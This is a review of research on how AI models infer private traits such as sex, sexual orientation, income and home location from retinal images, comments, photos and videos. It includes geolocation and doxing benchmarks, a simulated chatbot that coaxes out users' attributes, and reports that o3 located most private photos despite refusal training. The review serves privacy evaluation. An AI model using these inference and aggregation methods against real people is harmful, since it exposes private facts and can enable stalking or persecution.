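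Poplin and colleagues trained smaller models that highlight the parts of an image they rely on for a prediction. Eye doctors reviewed 100 images without knowing which prediction each one illustrated. For sex, the highlighted area was mainly the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but such highlighting does not identify which features of that area the model used.

Some of the cues are measurable. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical model that judges sex from features doctors can name, such as the shape of the optic disc and the path of the blood vessels. The model reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's optic discs were more oval, and one of their main arteries ran closer to the centre of vision. These features account for much of the signal, but probably not all of it, because the neural networks scored higher.

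People can also learn to see sex differences in the retina. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a neural network to look for new signs of these differences and taught them to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors identified sex no better than chance or than 31 non-experts, but afterwards they improved greatly. A tester who asked these doctors whether a retina reveals sex would have gotten a different answer before the training than after it.

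### Sexual orientation in dating-site photos

*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used about 35,000 photos from public profiles on an American dating site. All the people were white, and their stated orientation was the ground truth. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a classifier on these numbers to separate gay people from straight people.

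Given five photos of a gay person and five of a straight person, the classifier picked the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Human judges did little better than guessing. Like the Facebook figures, these percentages are AUCs, not precision. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the classifier ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. A random 100 would include about seven gay men.

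The main scientific dispute is about what the classifier detected. Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men in the sample had narrower jaws and larger foreheads on average, and linked this to a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and facial structure. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* argues that some of the visible differences are much more superficial. In the composite images, for example, the average straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow.

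Critics also pointed to camera angle. Photographing a face from below makes the jaw look larger and the forehead smaller, and the straight men's faces differed from the gay men's in the same way. If straight men more often hold the camera low when they take a dating photo, the classifier could detect that habit, and the composites would appear to show a difference in bone structure.

Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming played some part. They write that lesbians in the sample wore less eye makeup and that straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps. But they argue that grooming cannot explain everything, for several reasons:

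- The network had learned to recognize the same person across different photos, which should make it focus on features that do not change.
- The classifier performed about as well on a separate set of Facebook photos.
- Heat maps showed that it responded to the face and not the background.
- The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women.

None of these points rules out the critics' explanation. Makeup is on the face, so a heat map centred on the face cannot distinguish it from bone structure. The outline of a face changes with the camera angle. People also choose their Facebook photos, and probably follow similar habits. But the outline result does show that eyeshadow cannot be the whole explanation.

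Kosinski and Wang also list two successful replications by other teams with independently collected data, Leuner (2019) and Wang (2022). These replications make it less likely that the result was a fluke of one dataset. But to separate anatomy from presentation, researchers would need photos taken with the same camera position and lighting, without makeup, and ideally of people who were not trying to attract a partner.

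The dispute matters less for privacy than for whether the photo supports the inference. Kosinski and Wang point out that people make many grooming choices unconsciously, so a classifier that uses only grooming could still expose them. But if the signal comes from how people present themselves on dating sites, a passport photo might contain very little of it, and the classifier would still give an answer.

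### Can a human-judged label be wrong?

Taken together, these cases support an argument against letting people's own perception decide which inferences are ungrounded:

1. An inference is ungrounded if the input does not justify it.
2. Evaluators judge what an input justifies by what people can see or hear in it.
3. Models can use signals that people cannot see or hear.
4. Evaluators can therefore label an inference ungrounded when the input does support it.

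The first premise is OpenAI's definition. The second describes how the lists seem to have come about, and it would no longer hold if developers measured which traits a photo or recording reveals. Retinal photographs support the third best, because the signal for sex appeared in two different populations and eye doctors could later learn to see it. The X-ray results also support it, even if the signal comes partly from the scanner. The face study supports it less, because people can see makeup and caps, although the human judges made poor use of them.

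The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from specialized models. Gichoya, Poplin and their colleagues trained models on hundreds of thousands of images labeled with the trait. A general-purpose model might never learn the same signal, or might represent it internally without being able to report it. CheXzero is closer to a general-purpose model because its developers did not train it to predict demographics, but it handles only chest X-rays, and Yang and colleagues needed a trained readout to extract the demographic information. When medically trained testers tried GPT-4V on medical images in 2023, it sometimes answered the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence of what current models can do with such images.

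One objection is that a correlation in a dataset does not justify a claim about an individual. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) show how misleading a correlation can be in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained models on heart ultrasound videos from two California hospital systems. A model trained on videos from one system and tested on videos from the other predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71.

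The researchers then deliberately changed the mix of patients in the training data. In one version, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. A model can then predict race well by detecting sex, if the test patients have the same imbalance. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 (close to chance) to 0.85, depending on how strongly the researchers tied race to age or sex. When they tied sex to race instead, the AUC for sex stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

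So the objection is right about some inferences. The heart videos contained consistent evidence of sex but little evidence of race, and a single test on one dataset could have hidden that difference. Duffy and colleagues found that a patient's list of illnesses, without any video, predicted whether the patient was White with an AUC of 0.62. Many of those illnesses are visible in an ultrasound, so a model could infer race from them alone.

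An inference from a correlation can be reasonable. The link between a Packers logo and Wisconsin is a correlation, as is the link between a British accent and Britain, and most reasonable guesses about people depend on such patterns. They become unreasonable when the pattern does not hold for the group in question, or when the model states a probability as a fact. A model that says a speaker is "probably" from Britain can be justified even if this speaker grew up in Spain.

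It would be better to measure grounding. An input supports an inference to the extent that it makes the answer more likely than its base rate among people like those the model will be used on. Testers could check this by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the input, repeating the test on data from a different source, and varying the mix of groups as Duffy and colleagues did. They would still use human judgement to help find suspicious cases, but not to decide them.

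A drawback of this approach is that nobody can check a claim based on a pattern spread invisibly across an X-ray, whereas a user can check the claim that a photo shows a Packers logo. For the X-ray claim, the user has only the model's track record, which may be unknown for people like the one in the image. Someone could reasonably hold that an inference about a person is unjustified unless that person can inspect and dispute the reasons for it, however accurate the model is on average. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether justification requires such reasons or only accuracy.

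### True disclosures and false stereotypes

The label "ungrounded" also covers two different harms. One is true disclosure, where the model reveals a fact that the person wanted to keep private, as it could by calling a closeted man gay because of his photo. The other is false stereotyping, where the model outputs something untrue about a person because of the group they seem to belong to, such as describing a woman in a hospital as a nurse when she is a surgeon.

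In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI says that ungrounded inferences can lead to unfair treatment and demeaning portrayals, while sensitive trait attribution can increase surveillance and lead to worse service for people with certain voices. This division of harms holds only if each trait is in the right category. If a model could detect a trait that OpenAI classes as ungrounded, such as a speaker's occupation, its answers would also create a surveillance risk.

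A single score cannot measure both exposure and mislabeling, because a more accurate model exposes more people and mislabels fewer. Suppose two models each name the religion of the person in each of 100 photos, and one is right 90 times and the other 30 times. The first exposes 90 people's religion and mislabels 10 people, while the second exposes 30 and mislabels 70. A refusal test gives both models a score of zero because neither refused to answer. Their accuracy scores differ, but somebody still has to decide whether a high score is good or bad.

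The two harms also call for different test material. To measure disclosure, testers need real people whose true attributes they know, and they need to get past refusals to see what the model can do. To measure stereotyping, they can show the model pairs of pictures, real or synthetic, that differ only in the person's apparent sex or race, and see whether its answers about the person's job or character change. The example pictures of people in OpenAI's 2023 document were synthetic, so they can demonstrate a stereotype but not a disclosure, because they show no real person whose attributes could be revealed.

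To detect stereotyping, testers have to look at the direction of a model's errors as well as their number. A model that labels female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons is stereotyping, even if it makes fewer errors than an unreliable model that mislabels people at random. A guess based on a stereotype is also sometimes correct, in which case it exposes a private fact.

OpenAI tested how accurately GPT-4V recognized gender, race and age in public sets of face photos, and separately tested how often the model refused ungrounded questions. For GPT-4o's speech, OpenAI reported only a combined score for both categories.

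Wrong answers can also do as much damage as right ones. In Kosinski and Wang's example, 53 of the classifier's 100 highest-ranked men are straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, they could face the same danger as the 47 who are gay, because the authorities would act on the label without knowing whether it was true.

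## Personal attributes inferred from text, photos and video

Researchers usually test attribute inference by giving a model something a person wrote, photographed or filmed and asking it for attributes such as the person's age, sex or occupation. Scores for general-purpose models range from almost perfect to almost zero, sometimes for the same attribute. Much of that spread comes from differences in whom researchers tested and what they counted as correct.

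### Reddit comments

The 2023 study by Staab and colleagues is still the usual reference point for text, although the best model it tested, GPT-4, is long out of date. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. To keep the data away from contractors, the researchers read every profile themselves and labelled up to eight attributes per person. They rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to work out. The labelling took about 112 hours.

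Nine models then made three ranked guesses per attribute. On the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), though there were only 40 income labels. Its accuracy on income rose to 87% when its second guess also counted, perhaps because it tended to put "low income" ahead of "no income". Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about 1/240 of the time.

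The models also had less information than the labellers, who could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases. The labellers needed to know the forum, such as one for Houston residents, to assign 51 of the labels, but GPT-4 inferred many of those labels from the comments alone.

The 85.5% figure covers only the attributes that the researchers had enough evidence to label, so it doesn't measure the chance that GPT-4 can work out a given fact about a random Reddit user. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers could assign 1,184 of them, or 28%. They labelled sex for 60% of the profiles but income for only 10%, and the study did not score GPT-4's guesses about income for the other 90%.

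Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates, ages and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best at the easiest level, where the comments more or less stated the answer, and cut accuracy there by 41 percentage points. It cut accuracy by 14 points at the middle level, because deleting place names leaves clues like "hook turn" in the text. The paper reports a drop of 8 points at the hardest level, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 13 labels, in which case the drop is one extra wrong answer.

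Larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, got 51% right and the largest got 66%. In 2026, *On the Privacy of LLMs* found the same pattern within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size was a poor guide for comparing models from different families. For example, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Self-reported answers and chat logs

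Staab and colleagues' labels record what careful readers could infer. Matching what people say about themselves is harder, partly because nobody has first checked that the text contains a clue. The 2024 test of GPT-3.5 on dating-site essays compared the model's inferences with answers that OKCupid users had entered in their own profiles in 2012. The model read about 300 words per person, usually for 300 people, and gave a probability for each possible answer. The testers excluded profiles containing words that revealed the writer's gender.

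The Brier scores in this test add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so they range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The baseline does not use the essay and assigns each answer a probability equal to its share of the population.

| Attribute | Brier score, baseline | Brier score, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.27 | 50% | 86% |
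| Education (college or not) | 0.58 | 0.27 | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 60% | 82% |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 53% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.29 | 0.42 | 93% | 67% |

The model could infer a good deal about gender, education and ethnicity from the essays. Its top answers on age beat the baseline, but it was so overconfident that its Brier score was slightly worse. It did much worse on sexual orientation than someone who answered "straight" every time.

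People describe themselves in dating profiles, which makes their attributes easier to infer. On school essays about set topics, accuracy in inferring gender was about 80%. A brief comparison with a newer GPT-4 model found no clear improvement, so stronger models improve accuracy less consistently than the Reddit results suggest.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on real people with long histories. The researchers used 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users who had shown their age and sex in the tag beside their username, and filtered out comments that stated the answer directly. Given a person's whole history, GPT-4o was right 92.1% of the time across the two attributes, although seven histories were too long for the model to process. The researchers' own system, which first breaks a history into linked facts so that each guess can be traced to particular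 posts, was right 80.8% of the time on age and 88.5% on sex. They counted an age guess as right if the person's age fell within the range the model gave. The high accuracy in the 2023 study was therefore not just a product of its labels, at least for age and sex.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) looked at 2,166 personal details that a model inferred from people's conversations with chatbots. The model's first guess was right for 76.5% of them, and at least one of three guesses was right for 94.3%. First guesses were more accurate for demographic and economic facts (80.4%) than for mental health (74.6%), even though people disclosed those facts less often. People tend to hint at their mental health or hedge about it, so the model has to interpret what they write. It was least accurate on how often someone gets social or emotional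 support, at 39.6% on the first guess and 81.1% within three. When a question has only a few possible answers, three guesses cover most of them, so the first guess is the better measure.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated one designed to chat pleasantly while learning the user's location, age and sex. Other models played invented users and were instructed not to reveal these attributes. The chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time overall and 68% of the time for sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

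### Synthetic profiles

Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit data, because a file listing real people's homes and incomes would itself breach their privacy. Other teams therefore could not check the results or test new models on the same people. In response, *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthPAI, the collection of invented Reddit users mentioned above.

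To build SynthPAI, Yukhymenko and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 personal profiles, each with the eight attributes and a description of how the person writes. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to let their background show without stating it. GPT-4 suggested which attributes each comment revealed, and the researchers checked every comment and corrected the suggestions. Human readers could barely tell the comments from real ones. The researchers then used SynthPAI to repeat the main experiments of the 2023 study and reached the same conclusions as on real data.

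*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that synthetic users post less often than real ones and write much shorter comments. The final SynthPAI dataset keeps a label only if a reviewer could confirm it from the comments and it matched the invented profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels. As in the Reddit study, a score on SynthPAI measures accuracy on attributes that a reader has already found.

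Khan and colleagues compared three methods on part of SynthPAI, all using GPT-4o. The simplest, a single request, scored 88.7%, and the two more elaborate ones scored 88.3% and 86.7%. All three scores are close to GPT-4's score on real comments three years earlier. The more elaborate methods do not seem to find much that a single request misses on this kind of material.

### Photos without people

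Tömekçe and colleagues extended the test to pictures in 2024. They took photos from Reddit forums on subjects such as bedrooms, dogs and travel, and mostly avoided pictures of people. They labelled each photo from the image alone, with unlimited time and web searches. Then they read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. In their example, a photo suggests a dog owner in Madison with a middle income. The comments are consistent with the dog and the city but suggest a high income, so they drop the income label.

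This left 554 labels in eight categories: sex (128), the place shown in the photo (92), age (82), income (82), place of residence (77), education (36), occupation (31) and marital status (26). Each label has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 require increasing amounts of reasoning, level 4 requires a fact the labeller had to look up, and level 5 requires both. Most labels are at level 2 (204) or level 3 (170), and 36 are at level 5.

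GPT-4V was the most accurate of the seven models, at 77.6%. Given the sample of 554 labels, its true accuracy is probably between 74% and 81%. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, scored 66.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini-Pro at 60.8%, so a safeguard on the leading commercial models would not have stopped the public from making these inferences. GPT-4V was also far faster and cheaper than the human labellers. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a general test of visual reasoning.

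For 54 of the labels, the photos showed part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V was right on 88.9% of those labels and 76.4% of the rest, so it did not depend on a person being visible. Gemini-Pro's accuracy on sex was 52%, and it often responded that the poster's sex could not be determined without a person in the picture. The scoring counts that response as a failure, although it may be the most reasonable one for many pictures of a room.

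Some clues were too small for GPT-4V to read. When it could choose parts of a photo to enlarge, its accuracy in identifying the city or state of the person who posted the photo rose by about 6.5 percentage points, from just under 60%. Its accuracy in identifying the country did not change.

The check against comments catches only some wrong labels, because someone who never mentions their sex in 100 comments cannot contradict a label about it. If a labeller and the model both took a dressing table covered in cosmetics as a sign of a woman, the model's answer counted as correct whether or not a woman lived there. GPT-4V's 94.5% accuracy on sex may therefore partly reflect assumptions about men's and women's rooms that it shares with the labellers. This problem affects income less, since labellers and models agreed much less. GPT-4V matched 46.3% of the income labels, and the best of the seven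 models matched only 50%.

The photos and labels are not public, for the same reason as the Reddit comments. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a public set of 522 photos by leaving out personal facts, so it has questions about the photos' owners but no correct answers. Three older open models answered between 77% and 94% of the private questions, but the test cannot measure how often they were right.

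### Posts that combine text and pictures

Most social media posts contain both words and images. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what models infer from the two together. They created PRISM, a benchmark with more than 500 invented users, and drew each user's twelve attributes from realistic distributions, so that income fits occupation and hobbies fit age. Language and image models then generated matching posts and pictures. Six models, including Gemini, GPT-4o, Qwen and Grok, inferred the attributes first from the text alone and then from the text and pictures together. Two models graded the answers from 0 to 100.

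Pictures raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9 and for age from 7.2 to 44.0. They helped less with subjects that people tend to write about anyway. The score for hobbies fell from 70.2 to 61.6. Li and colleagues think this may be because the pictures added ambiguity.

The score for sex jumps mostly because the models can see what the user looks like, which is closer to reading than to inference. The average text score of 18.5 is more puzzling, because random guessing would score about 50. It means that the models often gave no usable answer, whereas GPT-4 reached 97.8% on real Reddit comments. Much of this difference comes from how people were selected. The Reddit study included only people whose comments revealed their sex, while PRISM includes every user, even those whose posts contain no clue.

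No model scored above 5.4 on income, and most scored below 2. Picking one of four income brackets at random would score about 25, so probably either the models declined to guess or the graders required something close to an exact figure. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can tell rich people from poor people.

Twenty graduate students did the same task on some of the profiles and could use search engines and chatbots. Li and colleagues report an average score of 37 for the students and 54 for Gemini. However, the twelve scores they list for Gemini average 49, not 54, and those for the other three models average 39 to 42, not 47 to 50. By these recalculated averages, Gemini was clearly ahead of the students and the other three models only slightly. The students did better than every model on education and relationship status but scored zero on income. They needed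 about eight hours in total, while the fastest model needed less than one.

### Everyday videos

Video adds movement and the order of events to what a photo shows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published. Half last less than 26 seconds. Models received the videos without sound and had to infer seven attributes of the person who made each one, or answer "unknown". Sixty other people tried the same task on ten videos each.

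The highest scores in Zhang and colleagues' study, which calls the models' ability superhuman, come from models that hardly ever answered. GPT-4o mini named an occupation in only 3.5% of cases and was right in 77% of those, so it found the right occupation in under 3% of all cases. People named an occupation every time and were right 30% of the time.

Qwen-VL-Max, the study's default model, answered more often. When it answered, it did better than people on four of the seven attributes. If "unknown" counts as a miss, it did worse than people on every attribute except location. Neither way of counting is entirely fair, since many short clips contain no evidence and "unknown" is then the right answer. Qwen-VL-Plus gives a cleaner comparison because it rarely declined to answer, except on marital status. It was about level with people on education, income and occupation, and worse on gender,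 age and location.

Income was again hard to infer. With six brackets, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Qwen-VL-Max was right 18% of the time and people 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 58% from still frames but answered for only 29% of the videos, which suggests a minority of clips contain a usable clue.

The models' explanations show that some of the evidence was weak. In one case, a model inferred that the person filming was a woman partly from slow camera movements over stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because no companion appeared. In another, it estimated a man's income from a visit to an expensive shopping centre where he bought no luxury goods.

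Zhang and colleagues tested the model's explanations by hiding an object and running the inference again. Hiding the person lowered accuracy on occupation by 7 percentage points, on age by 6 and on gender by 5. Hiding televisions lowered accuracy on income by 5 points. But hiding mobile phones, which the model had rated as very important for working out location, raised accuracy on location by almost 9 points. A model's stated reasons can therefore mislead users about which details to remove.

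The study's evidence that models use the order of events is weaker. When the researchers shuffled the frames, accuracy on marital status fell from 72% to 61%, but they did not report the drop as statistically significant. The model also gave no guess for about nine in ten videos, so a change in just a few answers could account for the drop.

### How harmless images add up

Someone who checks each photo before posting it may still reveal a fact that no single photo gives away. Suppose that 10% of people work at night. One person's photos include a blackout blind, an almost empty supermarket and a breakfast at dusk, each of which is three times as likely to appear in a night worker's photos as in anyone else's. The first photo raises the probability that they work at night from 10% to 25%, the second to 50% and the third to 75%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, so three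 photos of the same blind would count only once.

The chance that at least one photo contains a decisive clue, such as a legible work badge, also rises with the number of photos. If one photo in twenty contains such a clue, the chance is 40% for ten photos and 92% for fifty.

Khan and colleagues' results on Reddit comments suggest that people's occasional slips contribute a great deal to what models can infer from text. For the typical user, their system traced its guess to about 3% of the person's posts. Given only those posts, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. The system scored about 85% with the full history, so the remaining posts, or the links between them, must also have helped.

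The main experiment with several photos per person is Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each chose ten photos that hinted at their lives and then reported twelve facts about themselves, from age and income to personality type. Some volunteers who were worried about privacy supplied similar pictures from the internet instead of their own. On a sample of 50 people, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose with the number of photos:

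| Photos per person | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 62.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 80.1 |

The other three models showed the same rise and levelling off at about ten. The volunteers had picked their photos as a set to cover the twelve attributes, so leaving out half removed clues that the remaining photos didn't contain. The score might rise more slowly with an ordinary album, where many photos contain the same clues.

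The model scored even higher, at 90.5, when it worked in stages and compared photos with one another before drawing conclusions. Without the comparison stage, its score fell to 84.9, and its score on occupation fell from 94.3 to 79.6. Fifty people who looked at the same kind of photo sets averaged 75.5 and took more than eleven minutes per set, while the model took less than three and a half.

These scores look far better than those in the other photo and video tests, especially on income, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.1 from a single request and 93.6 in stages. The scoring explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on attributes with an ordered scale, such as income. If a guess one step off on a five-step scale earned 75 points and one two steps off earned 50, someone who always chose the middle step would never score below 50. For attributes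 such as occupation and age, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers, including its own. The researchers also noticed that the models tended to overestimate people's social and economic status. The rise in scores with more photos is more convincing than the scores themselves, because the same scoring rules applied however many photos were used.

Combining facts from separate images can also narrow down who someone is more than any one fact does. Suppose one photo places someone in a town of 20,000 people and another shows the uniform of a job that one resident in 500 does. About 40 people fit both. If a third photo shows a breed of dog that one household in 100 owns, probably at most one of the 40 fits all three. Sweeney's combination of postcode, birth date and sex worked the same way.

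In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025) demonstrate what they call a privacy chain. A vision-language model describes each image separately, and a language model then joins the descriptions into a timeline of what a person did and where. The images need a common feature to link them, and the three collections of test images centre on recognizable faces, car number plates and tattoos. The named people in the examples are celebrities, whom the models know from training, so the demonstration is weaker evidence of what the models could infer about strangers.

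Joining facts takes reasoning as well as perception. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 kinds of private information and concluded that reasoning, rather than perception alone, is the main source of the risk. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) notes that other researchers call such leaks compositional, meaning that the risk comes from the collection of images rather than any single one. A tool that checks photos one at a time before someone posts them would miss this risk.

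### Which attributes models infer reliably

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-4V, Gemini and Qwen-VL-Max, each in a different test. The figures are percentages, except those for synthetic posts, which are grades from 0 to 100. Figures are easier to compare between rows than between columns, because the first two tests include only attributes that human labellers could infer, and the video figures exclude "unknown" answers.

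| Attribute | Reddit comments (Staab and colleagues) | Reddit photos (Tömekçe and colleagues) | Synthetic posts with pictures (Li and colleagues) | Everyday videos (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 94.5 | 99.8 | 79.0 |
| Age | 78.3 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 49.9 |
| Place of residence | 86.2 | 87.0 | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 69.2 | 27.3 | 66.6 |
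| Education | 67.8 | 77.8 | 7.2 | 35.7 |
| Income | 62.5 | 46.3 | 1.2 | 18.4 |

Sex is the only attribute that models inferred well in all four tests. The evidence is strongest when the person is visible or has written many comments. When a photo or video shows only a room or a landscape, a correct answer may depend on a stereotype about what men and women own or film.

Models can usually infer someone's broad age range from a long comment history or from images of the person. Age is much harder to infer from a short clip that shows something other than the person. In the video study, accuracy on age was 80% for fashion videos, where people film themselves, and 22% for travel videos.

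Models' ability to infer where someone lives depends on whether the input contains a local clue, such as a regional phrase, a product, a sign or a team logo. With such a clue, they are good at naming the country but less good at naming the city. Occupation is easy to infer for people who write about their work or film it, but not for others.

How accurately models infer relationship status and education varies too much between tests to generalize. Comments often mention a partner or a course of study in passing, but pictures seldom show either directly, and a model may treat the absence of a partner in the picture as evidence that someone is single.

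Models cannot reliably infer income from text, photos or video. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* reported high scores for income, but volunteers had chosen the photos to hint at it, and the scoring gave credit for near misses. Possessions are a poor guide to earnings, since a student may live in a parent's expensive house and a well-paid person may film a plain kitchen. Abstract traits are also hard to infer. Even in that study, personality type had the lowest score of the twelve attributes, at 59.2 from a single request.

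Most of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and even Khan and colleagues' 2026 study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models would probably score higher where the input contains clues that older models missed. They can't recover a fact when the input contains no clue to it, and the human labellers found clues to income in only about one in ten Reddit profiles.

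## Location inferred from a photograph

A guess about where someone took a photo can be off by ten metres or ten thousand kilometres. The risk to privacy grows with precision, since a stranger learns little from the country but may be able to find someone's home from the street. OpenAI considered this risk before it released GPT-4V in 2023. It used public photo datasets to test "broad geolocation", such as naming the city, and found that in most cases the model's abilities "generally do not go deeper than the level of identifying a city". OpenAI thought this made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location with the model alone.

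The wording covers only most photos and only models working without a search engine. This kind of test also can't measure precision beyond the answer it asks for. If the right answer is the name of a city, a model that recognizes the exact street gets the same score as one that recognizes only the skyline.

Some researchers think OpenAI's 2023 finding was wrong. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes the computer scientist Alan Ritter, who says he and his colleagues found that vision-language models are among the best systems for locating photos. Their experiment compared models with three expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of Google Street View images. The experts were right 96% of the time and the best model 90%. But the models included GPT-5, which is much newer than GPT-4V, so the experiment is better evidence that the finding quickly went out of date than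 that it was wrong at the time.

### The o3 release

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that could crop, rotate and enlarge parts of a photo and search the web while answering. Users soon noticed that o3 could name cities, landmarks, restaurants and bars from photos, according to Mezha's *ChatGPT's new image processing feature sparks viral "reverse location search" trend*. *Reverse Location Search with ChatGPT* also mentions tests in which o3 got stuck in a loop or named the wrong place. The older GPT-4o often gave the same correct answer as o3, as *chatgpt is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* points out, so the ability partly existed before users noticed it.

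In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave o3 a photo from an outdoor bar in El Granada, a tiny town in California. The photo showed a bit of road, an ordinary house and some hills. The model worked for almost seven minutes, cropped the photo about 25 times, and guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away. Its second guess, the El Granada area, was right.

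Willison had switched off the model's memory of earlier chats. He also reasoned that o3 had not read the file's GPS tag, because its first guess would then have been right. But he later learned that ChatGPT gave o3 the user's rough location, in this case Half Moon Bay, the town next door, which may have helped it make the correct second guess. The model also gave convincing answers for photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from his home and with the GPS tags removed, so it did not depend on such help. A formal test has to rule out chat memory, GPS tags and the user's location as sources of the answer.

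The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) described cropping images and searching the web as strengths of the new models. Its safety tests for images covered sexual and self-harm content, requests to identify a person, and ungrounded inferences. o3 scored 100% for refusing ordinary requests to identify people and 95% when the requests were designed to get around the refusal. The corresponding scores for ungrounded inferences were 99% and 92%. None of the safety tests measured whether the models inferred location.

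OpenAI's tests of whether a model identifies people or makes ungrounded inferences could not replace a test of whether it infers locations. Someone can ask where a photo was taken without asking who is in it, and a guess based on a street sign is a grounded inference. A model could therefore pass both tests and still reveal a stranger's address.

When the news site TechCrunch asked about the trend, OpenAI replied that it improved its models with features such as visual reasoning and also trained them to refuse some requests. The refusal training seems to have had little effect on requests for a location. In the largest test of photos with private content, o3 gave a usable location for 81% of the photos.

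### How to score a guess

Testers measure the distance along the Earth's surface between the guessed point and the true one. They report a typical error, usually the median, or the share of guesses that fall within a set radius. Common radii are 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which roughly correspond to a street, city, region, country and continent.

Median and mean error can both hide the dangerous cases, in which a model finds someone's home. Suppose two models each try to locate ten people's homes. The first is 20 km off every time. The second is within 50 metres for four homes and 500 km off for the other six. The second model looks far worse by median error (500 km against 20 km) and mean error (300 km against 20 km), even though it is the only one that found any homes. The share of guesses within 1 km is the figure that matters to the residents, and it is zero for the first model and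 40% for the second.

GeoGuessr's own scoring has a similar weakness. Researchers at Stanford worked out that a guess earns about 5,000 × e^(−d/1,493) points, where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 5 km off earns 4,983 points and one 500 metres off earns 4,998, so finding the right street rather than just the right town barely changes the score. Much closer guesses in a few rounds can also outweigh slightly worse guesses in many. Willison's *o3 geoguessr* describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player. Patterson's guess was better in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points.

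### DoxBench

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DoxBench, a test built around photos that could expose someone's home. Doxing means publishing a person's private details, such as an address. The researchers took the 500 photos themselves with iPhones, mostly in California, and posed for the scenes that needed a person. The GPS positions recorded by the phones served as the ground truth. Because the photos did not come from the internet, a model was unlikely to have memorized them.

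The photos fall into six categories and three levels of risk. The highest level covers identifiable people in front of private homes. One category has 46 photos that show the surroundings mainly as a reflection, for example in a window or a car. Luo and colleagues based this category on the case of the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka, whose stalker worked out her address from a reflection in her eyes.

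The researchers tested 11 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, giving 13 sets of results. For comparison, 268 people without special expertise did the same task through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The table shows some of the first-guess results. The third column uses the 1,850-foot (about 560-metre) radius within which California's privacy law treats a location as precise. The last column is a combined score called Glare.

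| | Gave a usable location | Median error | Within 1,850 feet | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 17.0 bits |
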